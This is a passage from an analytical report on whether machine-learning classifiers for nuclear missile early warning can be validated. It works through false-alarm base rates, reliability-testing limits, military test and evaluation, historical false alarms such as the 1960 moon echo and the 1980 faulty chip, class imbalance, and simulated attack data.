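In *Loose cannons* (2020), Blair describes how both sides step up surveillance and raise the readiness of their forces at the start of a crisis. Each side may do this defensively, but the other can mistake it for preparation to strike. This activity changes the traffic that sensors pick up and also informs the intelligence estimate used as the prior, so one misreading can distort both. Blair adds that leaders who expect a strike are predisposed to believe an alarm.

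An adversary about to attack may try to produce fewer signals than usual. Blum and Pate-Cornell applied their warning model to Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was informative, though analysts misinterpreted it at the time. A system built on the assumption that radio traffic increases before an attack would have lowered its estimate of the risk in response to the silence. The detection rate may therefore also be lower in a crisis than in trials.

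For a learned classifier, all of this is distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the data it processes in use. Messmer considers the gap between peacetime and crisis data a key challenge for AI in nuclear decisions, because few data from nuclear crises exist.

*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's data on false alarms to study a lengthy crisis in which the superpowers were prepared to launch on warning. It concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about 50% of such crises. If "lengthy" means 30 days, the chance of such a false alarm is about 2.3% per day, or about 23 times the rate in the example. With a prior probability of an attack of 1% per day and a detection rate of 99%, an alarm this severe would be true about 30% of the time.

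The table shows how the share of true alarms changes with the two inputs, keeping the detection rate at 99%:

| Chance of attack per day | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 1,000 days | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 days | about 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 per 1,000 days | about 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 per 100 days | about 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 per 10 days | about 9% |

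If false alarms become ten times as frequent in a crisis, an alarm that seemed 91% likely to be true is only 50% likely to be true. An evaluator with only peacetime records can't rule out such an increase.

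## Counting the tests needed and what military testing can supply

Peacetime records are also too short to prove that a system's false alarm rate is low enough. In the worked example, 90% of alarms were true only if the system raised no more than about 1.1 false alarms per million days, which is roughly one every 2,500 years.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no failures occur, statisticians by convention rule out values of *p* that would make this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure,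 an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 1% of the time.

For false alarms, each day of operation can count as a trial. Showing a rate below 1.1 per million days takes 3 ÷ 0.0000011, or about 2.7 million days (some 7,500 years), without a false alarm. A single false alarm would extend the wait to nearly 12,000 years. Counting tracks instead of days doesn't shorten the wait, because the permitted rate per track shrinks in proportion.

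The system would also have to be much better than required to have a good chance of passing the test. A system that only just met the requirement would have a 5% chance of getting through the 7,500 years without a false alarm. For a 90% chance, its actual false alarm rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the maximum allowed.

Testing can support modest claims. Eight years without a false alarm would support the rate of one per 1,000 days from the same example. If engineers could replay all 56 years of data since the first Defense Support Program launch through a new classifier, and it never raised a false alarm, they could claim with 95% confidence that it would raise no more than one every 19 years. At that rate, only about 6% of alarms in calm times would be true.

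Measuring how often a system misses attacks requires testing it on real attacks, and none are available. Showing with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of attacks would take 299 attacks without a miss, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times is just under 0.05. If the system missed one, it would take 473. Showing that it detects at least 90% would take 29 attacks without a miss, and showing that it detects more than half would still take five.

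A single attack with 299 missiles would not provide 299 independent tests either, because the missiles would fly on the same day, past the same sensors and under the same enemy plan. One fault could hide many of them at once, so the attack would be little more than one test of whether the system recognises an attack.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plants long before anyone proposed machine learning for nuclear warning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software exactly at that limit would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait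 for a failure to about 114 years.

Software counts as "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in ten million hours. A limit of 1.1 false alarms per million days meets that definition, since it allows about one in 22 million hours. Running extra copies of the software would help even less in a warning system than in an aircraft, because every copy would use data from the same sensors. An odd reflection that caused a false alarm in one copy would probably cause one in all of them.

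Fixing faults as they appear would also take too long. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which removing six bugs had cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. They extended the trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required failure rate. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because rarer faults take longer to find.

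Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by way of Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no view about a program's reliability and watches it run without failure for a time *t*₀, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

Ten years without a failure therefore give an even chance of ten more, but only a 9% chance of another hundred. An observer can be more confident than this only by starting out more confident. In one of their examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe in that figure before testing.

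Slow systems are an exception if testers can run them much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day could reach their one-in-a-billion standard after about 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Attack warning might seem to qualify, because if a computer could process a day of sensor data in one minute, a hundred computers could process 2.7 million days of data in about 19 days.

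Nobody has 2.7 million different days of sensor data, so software would have to generate nearly all of them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), who returned to the subject after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are right can be trusted. If the generated days leave out some rare kind of sunlight on cloud, the system can pass all 2.7 million and still give a false alarm the first time that light occurs.

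### What can be added to tests

Engineers can supplement testing with mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, for instance that it never reports an attack unless two sensors have each registered something. Such a proof covers every possible input, which no amount of testing does. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. To prove that software recognises a nuclear attack, engineers would first need an exact description of how every plausible attack looks to the sensors. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) also warn that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee how learned models behave. Their paper, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, is a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations.

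Another approach is diversity, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail together about once in ten billion hours. Such high reliability depends on that independence, which would itself take too long to test. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that actually fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely reveal no shared failure, and the engineers would conclude that their system was a thousand times better than it is.

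Experiments give reason to expect shared failures. In the best known, Knight and Leveson ran a million test cases on 27 versions of one program, and far more versions failed on the same cases than would be expected if they failed independently. Some inputs are hard, and separate teams make mistakes on the same ones. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* reports clear evidence that diversity gives some gain over a single version. But several classifiers trained on the same archive of missile tracks would probably share its gaps, however different their internal designs.

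The evaluator can also look at how the developer built the system. Simple designs, and small changes to designs that have worked, deserve more trust than new and complicated ones. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should plan for validation from the start, for example by limiting the number of parts that interact. The developer's record also provides some evidence, but it is limited. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if ten out of ten earlier projects met their requirements, the chance that the next one does is 11/12, or about 92%. That would be a good record for a builder of ordinary software, but it leaves an 8% chance that the warning system fails to meet its requirements.

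Combining all this evidence justifies more confidence than any single piece, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the improvement is not dramatic. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such extreme reliability from software. Under guidelines for British nuclear power stations at the time, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act), and had to rely on separate safety mechanisms for any further reliability. By the rule of three, showing even that failure rate takes 30,000 demands without a failure. Reactor engineers can stage these on a test rig because they know what the instruments would read in an overheating reactor, but when measuring how often a system misses nuclear attacks, each demand is a nuclear attack.

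### How the military tests a system before use

Test and evaluation, the formal process of trials and analysis before a military service accepts a system, draws on all these kinds of evidence. At each step, someone has to assume that the trials represent real use.

Military testing begins with a requirement, in which the service states what the system must do, how well and in what conditions. For example, it must pass on 99% of tracks from certain missile types in any season. For attack warning, someone also has to describe the attacks, and can do so only from intelligence estimates and guesses about an enemy's plans. If the real attack doesn't fit that description, the later steps will have tested the system against the wrong attacks.

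In developmental testing, the next stage, the contractor and the programme's managers check the system against its specification, often one part at a time. For a classifier, this includes testing on held-out tracks, which are only as representative as the archive they come from. The roughly 100,000 tracks in the study of False Track Reduction may be a reasonable sample of an ordinary year, but none came from a nuclear attack.

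Where live trials are impossible, testers use simulations. An official must first accredit each simulation, which means certifying that it is good enough for a stated purpose. To check a simulation's accuracy, engineers can record a test launch, simulate the same launch and compare the two. But they have no recording of several hundred missiles rising at once in a nuclear war, so the official has to judge whether a simulation that is accurate for one missile is also accurate for hundreds.

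Operational testing then gives the complete system to the kind of crews who will use it. Its purpose, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, is to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specification. A warning crew can work on live data for months, but those data contain no attack. Testers can also feed an exercise attack into the system, though they wrote the attack themselves, and the crew may well behave differently in a real one.

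*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains that the official who decides whether to accept a system is usually outside the test organisation and also weighs cost, schedule and how badly the service needs it. Acceptance therefore doesn't mean that every claim about the system has passed a test. The paper reviews 240 test practices and identifies a condition behind the established methods. Testers need not list every behaviour in advance, but they must be able to bound the possibilities well enough "for a sample to stand for the whole". The review covers AI agents and leaves out classifiers like those in missile warning, but the condition applies to classifiers too. An archive that contains no real attacks can't meet it for the most important claim, that the system will detect a real attack.

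After acceptance, the service monitors the system in use. This provides real evidence about false alarms every day, but none about missed attacks until an attack occurs.

### Rules, guidance and staff in 2025 and 2026

The US military has known for years that its test methods are poorly suited to AI. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) quotes a national commission that found the older methods "not sufficient" for AI systems. In 2023 the US National Academies published a report on the difficulties of testing AI-enabled systems for the Air Force.

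Under a more recent framework from Kapusta and colleagues, a developer writes down claims about a system and supports each with evidence and an argument that stakeholders can examine. The top claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". This would help an evaluator who has already divided "detects a nuclear attack" into separate claims, because it would show which ones have no evidence. But the framework can't supply that evidence, and Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that the need for test data "can exceed what is feasible to collect". The developer of an attack-warning system could honestly satisfy the framework by limiting the scope to ordinary launches, but then the assurance wouldn't cover the system's main purpose.

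Meanwhile, the Pentagon has fewer people to check such claims. Its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the operational testing of major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's failures in Vietnam, and made it independent of the services that buy the weapons. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It had employed 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions".

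The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee testing for the 173 weapon programmes on its list. A letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, which Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August, cites further figures from the audit. Authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30 (Military Times counted staff instead), and the oversight list had previously contained 265 programmes. The members want the cuts reversed, but they give page references to the audit for their figures.

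Some of the details are directly relevant to nuclear warning. Staff reported that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that for about two months they had no access to a contractor's central store of test data. They also had less access to the secure rooms that highly classified work requires. But the reorganisation created a "space and strategic" area within the office, which presumably covers missile warning. According to the letter, the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website by July 31, 2026, so outsiders have lost a public source of information on how major systems perform in tests.

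A full staff could notice when a contractor's test data leave out a missile type or when a programme overrates a simulation, though it could not have produced 299 attacks. The GAO warned that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". In a warning system these are the most dangerous shortfalls, because its users would not know to allow for them.

### Why retraining reopens the results

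A test record applies only to the version of the system that was tested. When engineers retrain a classifier on new data, any part of its boundary between "missile" and "not a missile" can shift. Suppose the old and new versions each misclassify 100 tracks in a test set of 10,000. Despite the equal error rates, the new version may fail on 60 tracks that the old one got right, and those could include the only examples of some rare missile.

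Ordinary software has this problem too. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure arising from the repair. With hand-written rules, though, an engineer can often work out which cases a changed line affects and concentrate the tests there, whereas retraining a model leaves no short list of affected cases to test.

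Strictly, then, the count of clean days restarts at zero. If developers retrained once a year and counted only the days since, the rule of three could never exclude a rate of three false alarms a year. They should rerun all the old tests on the new version, since this takes little effort and catches obvious damage. But each time they use scores on the same test set to choose between versions, they fit the software a little more closely to that set, and the scores become a poorer guide to how it will handle unfamiliar tracks.

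Kapusta and colleagues call for periodic retesting and careful control over which version is in use. Leaving the model unchanged would preserve its track record, but new missiles would appear and sensors would age, so a model that was ready when it was deployed could become "un-ready", in Browne and Bailey's word. A military service has to choose between an older version with a longer track record and a newer one updated for the latest missiles.

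### The objection that nothing in nuclear warning is validated

A defender of machine learning can reply that if a lack of real attacks disqualifies a classifier, it should also disqualify the whole warning system. The radars, hand-written rules and crews in that system have never faced a nuclear missile attack either, yet nuclear-armed states have relied on them for decades.

Much of this is right. Butler and Finelli were writing about conventional software, and their arithmetic applies equally to rules that engineers write and rules that a program derives from data. The 299 attacks needed for testing are missing for both. A hand-written rule about how many missiles make an attack is also a guess about an enemy's plans, and being able to read the rule doesn't make it correct. Crews have their own ways of failing under pressure, and no exercise can fully reproduce the pressure of a real attack.

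Ordinary tests are better evidence of how a radar would perform in an attack than of how a learned decision boundary would, because only the radar's performance follows from known physics. A radar's range depends on its power, its antenna and the size of the target's echo. Engineers check the range against satellites and test missiles, and a real warhead reflects the pulse by the same physics. The results therefore apply to most of what the radar would have to do in an attack, although jamming or a very large number of objects could still defeat it.

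Testers can also choose better tests when they can read the rules. If a rule alerts the operator when a source burns for more than 60 seconds, testers can try 59 and 61 seconds to check that it works as written. With a classifier, they may find an irregularity in its decision boundary only by chance.

The argument from predictable failures is weaker. Browne and Bailey write that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. This is a good reason to trust a radar antenna more than a classifier, but a poor one to trust conventional software more, because, as Littlewood and Strigini stress, such software also fails on obscure combinations of events. Old and new warning software therefore differ in degree. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) are about right when they write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed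 Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that validating weapons in peacetime is an old problem and modern AI makes it harder. Their example is a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe, where repeated tuning could fit it to European conditions and spoil its performance in the tropics.

If the objection is right that no part of nuclear warning has ever been proven against an attack, that is a reason to be wary of launching on any warning, including one from the old system. It does little to justify adding another component with the same gap.

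A fairer standard might be whether the classifier does better than the software it would replace. The evaluator can test part of this by running both on the same live data and comparing their errors. False tracks are so common that a difference in how well the two reject them would show up within weeks, but the comparison would not reveal whether they would respond differently to a nuclear attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a nearly identical case, replacing an alarm system that warns an operator of danger. They write that the risk is easy to assess only if the new model mimics the old one almost perfectly. A government would have little reason to buy a classifier that did so.

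## Collecting real data: launches, missile wars and past false alarms

To run old and new software side by side, an evaluator needs records of what the sensors detected. Such records exist even without nuclear attacks, because missiles and rockets take off every week and American warning radars have detected things that only resemble them since 1960.

### Launches in peace and war

The Space Force's 2023 figures include five or six real missile events a month, or roughly 65 a year. That seems low, because there were more than 200 space launches worldwide that year. The Space Force presumably leaves out many launches or counts a whole salvo as one event. The evaluator would have to find out which, because they can't use an archive that lists a salvo as one event to check whether software counts missiles correctly.

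Recent wars have added many missile salvos. The Israeli military counted more than 120 ballistic missiles in Iran's April 2024 attack and about 180 in the October 2024 attack. Israeli officials put the total for the twelve-day war of June 2025 at roughly 550. Russia has been firing missiles at Ukraine since 2022, and the 2026 war with Iran included more salvos.

For some purposes these records are better than test flights, because nobody announced the launches and many plumes appeared close together. They can validate claims that a launch occurred and, for the missile types involved, which type it was. They can also partly validate counts and predicted landing areas, although interceptors destroy many missiles in flight, leaving no impact point to compare with the prediction.

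A salvo of conventional missiles can be a positive example for detecting launches and a negative example for detecting nuclear attacks. Software should report that Iran has launched 180 missiles, but it should not report a nuclear attack. Hardly anything else in a peacetime archive is as hard to distinguish from a nuclear attack as such a salvo.

None of this can substitute for data from a nuclear first strike. Iran's missiles have a much shorter range than an intercontinental missile and burn for less time, so satellites have less of a plume to observe. They launch from Iran rather than from Siberian silos or submarines and never cross the Arctic, so the radars at Clear and Pituffik record no tracks to match with the satellite data. The 550 missiles Iran fired in June 2025 averaged fewer than 50 a day, whereas a first strike might involve several hundred in a few minutes.

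In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater expected that submarine-launched missiles could destroy much of the ground-based warning network before the intercontinental missiles arrived. During the later part of an attack, the software would then receive data only from the sensors and links that had survived, and no archive contains American warning data from a network under nuclear attack.

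An enemy would also try to jam the radars and hide the missiles. The US Air Force recognised the jamming problem after tests in 1961 and asked for ten countermeasures, estimated to cost over $40 million, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the Arctic radars. The Air Force also had one radar in Alaska modified to detect missiles launched at low angles from a certain area, which the other radars would have missed. Engineers could do this from geometry alone, whereas a classifier would have needed examples of such launches.

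Real launches can also produce false alarms. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memo (Odom, 1980), called launches from there "not unusual". The warning system detected the launches correctly but badly misjudged where one of the missiles might land. Its projected track covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, which was enough for senior officers to hold a conference.

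### What the log of 1979 and 1980 contains

Examples of "no attack" are plentiful because every day so far has provided one. The best public count of ambiguous cases comes from Hart and Goldwater, who investigated after two false alarms in June 1980.

In 1979, officers at four command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, for example after someone repositioned a sensor or a sensor picked up something that was clearly no threat. They held another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, the figures were 2,159 and 69. Over those eighteen months, officers evaluated a possible threat about twice a week. Four cases in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up. No case had ever reached the final level, which would have included the president.

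Hart and Goldwater explain that there were so many because the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every missile, and various things in the atmosphere and on the ground have infrared signatures similar to a missile's.

This log would make a decent training set for common heat sources but a poor one for equipment faults, because nobody recorded computer and communications errors until June 1980. NORAD spokesmen could only say that such errors might happen two or three times a year.

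The conferences are also unreliable as training labels. On June 3, 1980, an officer called a threat assessment conference after everyone had concluded that the data were false, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Three days later, bomber crews started their engines on another false warning, yet that incident is not among the four. A model trained to predict the conference level would therefore learn how officers used the conferences as well as how to recognize missiles.

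### The moon, a chip and a research rocket

The radar station at Thule (now Pituffik) in Greenland began limited operation on October 1, 1960. Its search radars sent out two fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizontal. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would estimate its path from the crossings.

On October 5 the moon rose through the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. The display at NORAD went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. Ray writes that the staff treated this as a false alarm because the computer predicted no impacts. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* explains that the radar pulses took 2.6 seconds to travel to the moon and back, but their echoes looked on the screens like those from much nearer missiles. An echo from the limit of the radar's range, about 4,600 kilometres, takes only 0.03 seconds.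 Presumably the radar had sent many more pulses by the time the moon's echo arrived, and the equipment measured the delay from one of those instead of from the original pulse.

Accounts differ on how serious it was. *Time* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, while Ray's version is calm. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, says the warning came with a certainty of 99.9%, a figure that Ray doesn't give. If the figure is right, it is a good reason to distrust confidence scores, since a score can only reflect the explanations that someone has built into the system. In 1957 the Air Force had required the designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but according to Wright nobody had considered the moon. Engineers then kept the moon's echoes out of the computer, and the moon caused no more alarms.

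The alarm of June 3, 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m., when the display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count then jumped to 200, according to a Pentagon record published by the National Security Archive. Strategic Air Command's duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. When asked, NORAD reported no sign of a launch. The Nebraska display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Some time later, the display at the Pentagon's command centre showed submarine-launched missiles.

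Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had decided the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the command posts' displays showed different numbers, and the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce.

The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages. NORAD continuously checked its lines by sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD reproduced the error on June 6 while looking for its source, and the bomber crews started their engines again. But *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that Defense Secretary Harold Brown later told President Carter that the suspected 46-cent circuit would not fail again under tests.

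NORAD changed the message format, added error checks and gave its staff their first display of what it was sending out. The Department of Defense told the president in *False Alerts* (1980) that NORAD had also stopped using the warning computer as its main source of warning data for the other command posts.

Even a perfect classifier for sensor tracks could not have prevented this alarm. It could have correctly output "no attack" in Colorado while the display in Nebraska showed 200 missiles. The evaluator therefore needs test records from the whole chain, including the communication lines and displays after the classifier.

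On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the northern lights. Officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station detected the rocket, and its altitude and distance closely matched those of an American submarine-launched Trident II missile, according to *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022). *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* (Wright, 2015) explains that the rocket's path suggested a warhead meant to explode high in the atmosphere, which could blind Russian radars before a larger attack.

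Norway had announced the launch about a month earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The alert went up to President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Russian officers then judged that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*.

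Experts disagree about how dangerous this was. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but also cites Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, who thinks the danger was exaggerated. The radar had correctly tracked a real rocket, but the information that would have identified the rocket was in a letter. Software with only the radar data would have had no better chance of identifying it than the crew had.

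### Why the next false alarm will probably have a new cause

The Thule radars later produced false alarms for other reasons. Vehicles driving near the antennas caused electrical interference, as did signal generators that technicians used for maintenance. Then the growing number of satellites and satellite fragments in orbit began to set off alarms as they crossed both radar fans, until engineers installed a fix in July 1961. The table lists these early cases with the four threat assessment conferences and the Norwegian rocket.

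| Date | Cause | Did the sensors detect a real object? |
|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | The rising moon | Yes |
| 1960–61 | Vehicles and test equipment near the radars | No |
| 1961 | Satellites and their fragments | Yes |
| October 1979 | An old rocket body falling out of orbit | Yes |
| November 1979 | Training data in the live system | No |
| March 1980 | Soviet training launches | Yes |
| June 1980 | A faulty chip | No |
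| January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | Yes |

Only the rocket body of October 1979 is close to a repeat. A radar in Oregon took it for a submarine-launched missile, eighteen years after engineers had solved much the same problem at the Arctic stations. (The Soviet alarm that Petrov judged false in 1983 would add yet another cause.)

A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised for wartime codebreaking can roughly estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of cases. If the satellites and the rocket body count as one kind, six kinds occur once among eight cases, so the estimate is 6/8, or 75%. If the Soviet launches and the Norwegian rocket also count as one kind, because both were real launches that someone misjudged, the estimate falls to 4/8, or 50%. Both estimates are high, though eight cases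 are too few to make them precise.

The causes of false alarms rarely repeat, partly because engineers look for the cause of each alarm and remove it. Most of the serious false alarms on record therefore have causes that have already been fixed. A model trained on those records would learn, for example, to reject false alarms caused by the moon, which the computer already ignores.

A model may still get a new case right. The moon took 20 minutes to move from one fan to the other, and a classifier that had learned how fast missiles climb might have rejected it as too slow. An evaluator can partly test this ability by, for example, training the model without any of the satellite alarms and then checking how it handles them. Repeating this for each known cause would give a more realistic result than holding back cases at random, which puts near-copies of the same alarm in both the training data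 and the test. But the result would rest on fewer than ten causes and would leave out the one that matters, a cause nobody has thought to include.

Hand-written rules have the same weakness. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that rule-based systems often perform poorly in novel situations. The alarms in the table went no further because people found a different reason to doubt each one.

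### A perfect score for a useless model

Even with good records, the usual way of scoring a classifier fails when one class is very rare, a problem known as class imbalance. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right:

accuracy = (attacks detected + non-attacks correctly rejected) ÷ all cases.

The Space Force has about 1,200 false events for every real launch. A program that always answered "no launch" would be 99.92% accurate and would never detect a missile. The problem is worse for nuclear attacks, because a program that always answered "no attack" would score 100% on the entire record since 1960. Falcone and colleagues warn that a long run of correct "no attack" answers can convince operators and leaders that a system is more accurate than it is.

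Class imbalance affects training as well as scoring. If training minimises the total error on 1,200 false events and one launch, getting the launch right reduces that total very little. Engineers can correct for this by counting an error on a launch 1,200 times as heavily, or by repeating each launch many times in the training data. They can also replace accuracy with the average of two rates, the share of launches detected and the share of false events rejected. The program that always answers "no launch" then scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, an average of 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

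All these remedies need at least a few examples of the rare class. The archive contains no attacks, so weighting errors on attacks a million times more heavily adds nothing to the total error. The share of attacks detected would be 0 ÷ 0, so any average that includes it is undefined.

### Learning only what is normal

Anomaly detection seems to avoid the problem because it needs no examples of attacks. Engineers train a model on ordinary data alone to estimate how likely any combination of readings is on an ordinary day. The software then flags a new record if its estimated probability falls below a threshold. There are decades of ordinary data, and the evaluator can measure how often the software flags a quiet day.

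But an unusual record is not necessarily evidence of an attack. An anomaly detector estimates only how probable a record is on a quiet day. To work out how much the record should change the odds of an attack, an evaluator also needs to know how probable it is during an attack. Suppose a record would turn up on one quiet day in 100,000. If it would turn up in one attack in ten, seeing it multiplies the odds of an attack by 10,000. If it would turn up in only one attack in a million, seeing it divides the odds by ten, even though the record is just as unusual.

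The officers on duty in June 1980 took the very strange numbers on their displays as evidence of a fault, because they expected a real attack to follow a sensible pattern. An anomaly detector connected to an alarm would have set it off in response to the same numbers. But the officers' reasoning was also risky, because a real attack might not follow the expected pattern. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

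An attack might also start out looking ordinary. If Soviet training launches from near the Kurils were "not unusual" in 1980, an attack that began with a few launches from the same place might not have stood out until the missiles were well into their flight. What counts as normal also changes. A model trained on quiet data from the late 1950s would have classed the satellites of 1961 as anomalies, along with the first large salvo of a new conventional war. Engineers can retrain the model to treat such events as normal, but that makes it less sensitive to anything that resembles them, including the opening of an attack.

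Anomaly detection could still be useful as a check on a classifier. If it flagged a record as unlike the training data, an operator would know to give the classifier's score little weight. Evaluators can test these flags with real cases such as the moon or a new type of rocket. They don't need examples of an attack, because the flags don't indicate whether one is happening.

### Records that outsiders cannot get

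Much of this evidence is secret, and the public records are old. Hart and Goldwater wrote a classified and an unclassified version of their report. Another false alert, on May 28, 1980, a few days before the famous ones, did not become public until 2012. For a few seconds, one American command post displayed 2,020 missiles and another displayed 9,000. The National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains government documents, complained that reviewers had censored a memo about this alert "massively and overzealously". In 2022 it published further records on false alarms in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, including reports that more than a thousand missiles were heading for the United States.

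An outside evaluator's list of false alarms is incomplete, and outsiders cannot measure how much is missing. Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that failures of the warning system had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. Minor failures like these would be the most useful data for training and testing because they are probably more common than serious ones, but they are also the least likely to become public.

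Governments understandably keep detailed records of false alarms secret, because the records would show an enemy what the sensors can't distinguish. They also say little about their software. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) found that nuclear-armed states had published few details of what they want AI to do in their nuclear forces. Without the false-alarm records, an outside scientist can examine a developer's method but can't repeat the test.

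Secrecy also keeps states from learning from each other's mistakes. In 2015, when China did not yet have a warning system that would allow launch on warning, Wright predicted that it would discover surprises and bugs as it built one, just as the United States and the Soviet Union had. Chinese engineers could read about the false alarms caused by the moon and the 46-cent chip, but they could not have had the sensor data from those nights, or from the thousands of uneventful nights that a classifier would also need.

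## Filling the gap with simulated attacks

No state can obtain sensor data from a nuclear missile attack, so developers who want examples have to simulate them. A program computes the sensor records from assumptions about the missiles, their surroundings and the sensors. Falcone and colleagues expect machine learning for early warning to depend on such simulated data. They warn that wrong intelligence about an enemy's missiles would bias the training, and that there may be too few real events to reveal the mistake.

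### From an attack plan to a labelled record

A simulation starts with an attack plan, which lists the missiles and their launch sites, launch times and targets. The plan relies on the same guesses about the enemy as the requirements in military testing, and nobody can check it by measurement. An enemy's exercises may offer hints, but the enemy could practise one plan and carry out another.

The program then computes each missile's trajectory from its thrust, weight, burn time and steering. If a missile has flown, analysts can check these figures against recordings of its test flights, and the physics of the coasting phase is well understood. Some figures remain estimates even after a test. North Korea, for example, has fired its intercontinental missiles on very steep paths that end in the sea near Japan, so nobody has recorded one on the flatter path it would take to North America.

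Next come the signatures, meaning how the missiles appear to each kind of sensor. The infrared light that reaches a satellite from a plume is roughly

E = I × τ ÷ R²

where I is the plume's brightness in the satellite's direction, τ is the share of the light that gets through the atmosphere, and R is the distance. For a given radar, the strength of the echo is proportional to σ ÷ R⁴, where σ measures how large the warhead appears to the radar. Suppose the simulation assumes a σ ten times too large. It will then overestimate the radar's range by the fourth root of ten, or about 1.8. A radar that detects the simulated warhead at 4,000 kilometres would detect the real one only at about 2,250. A warhead flying straight at the radar at 7 kilometres per second covers the difference in about four minutes.

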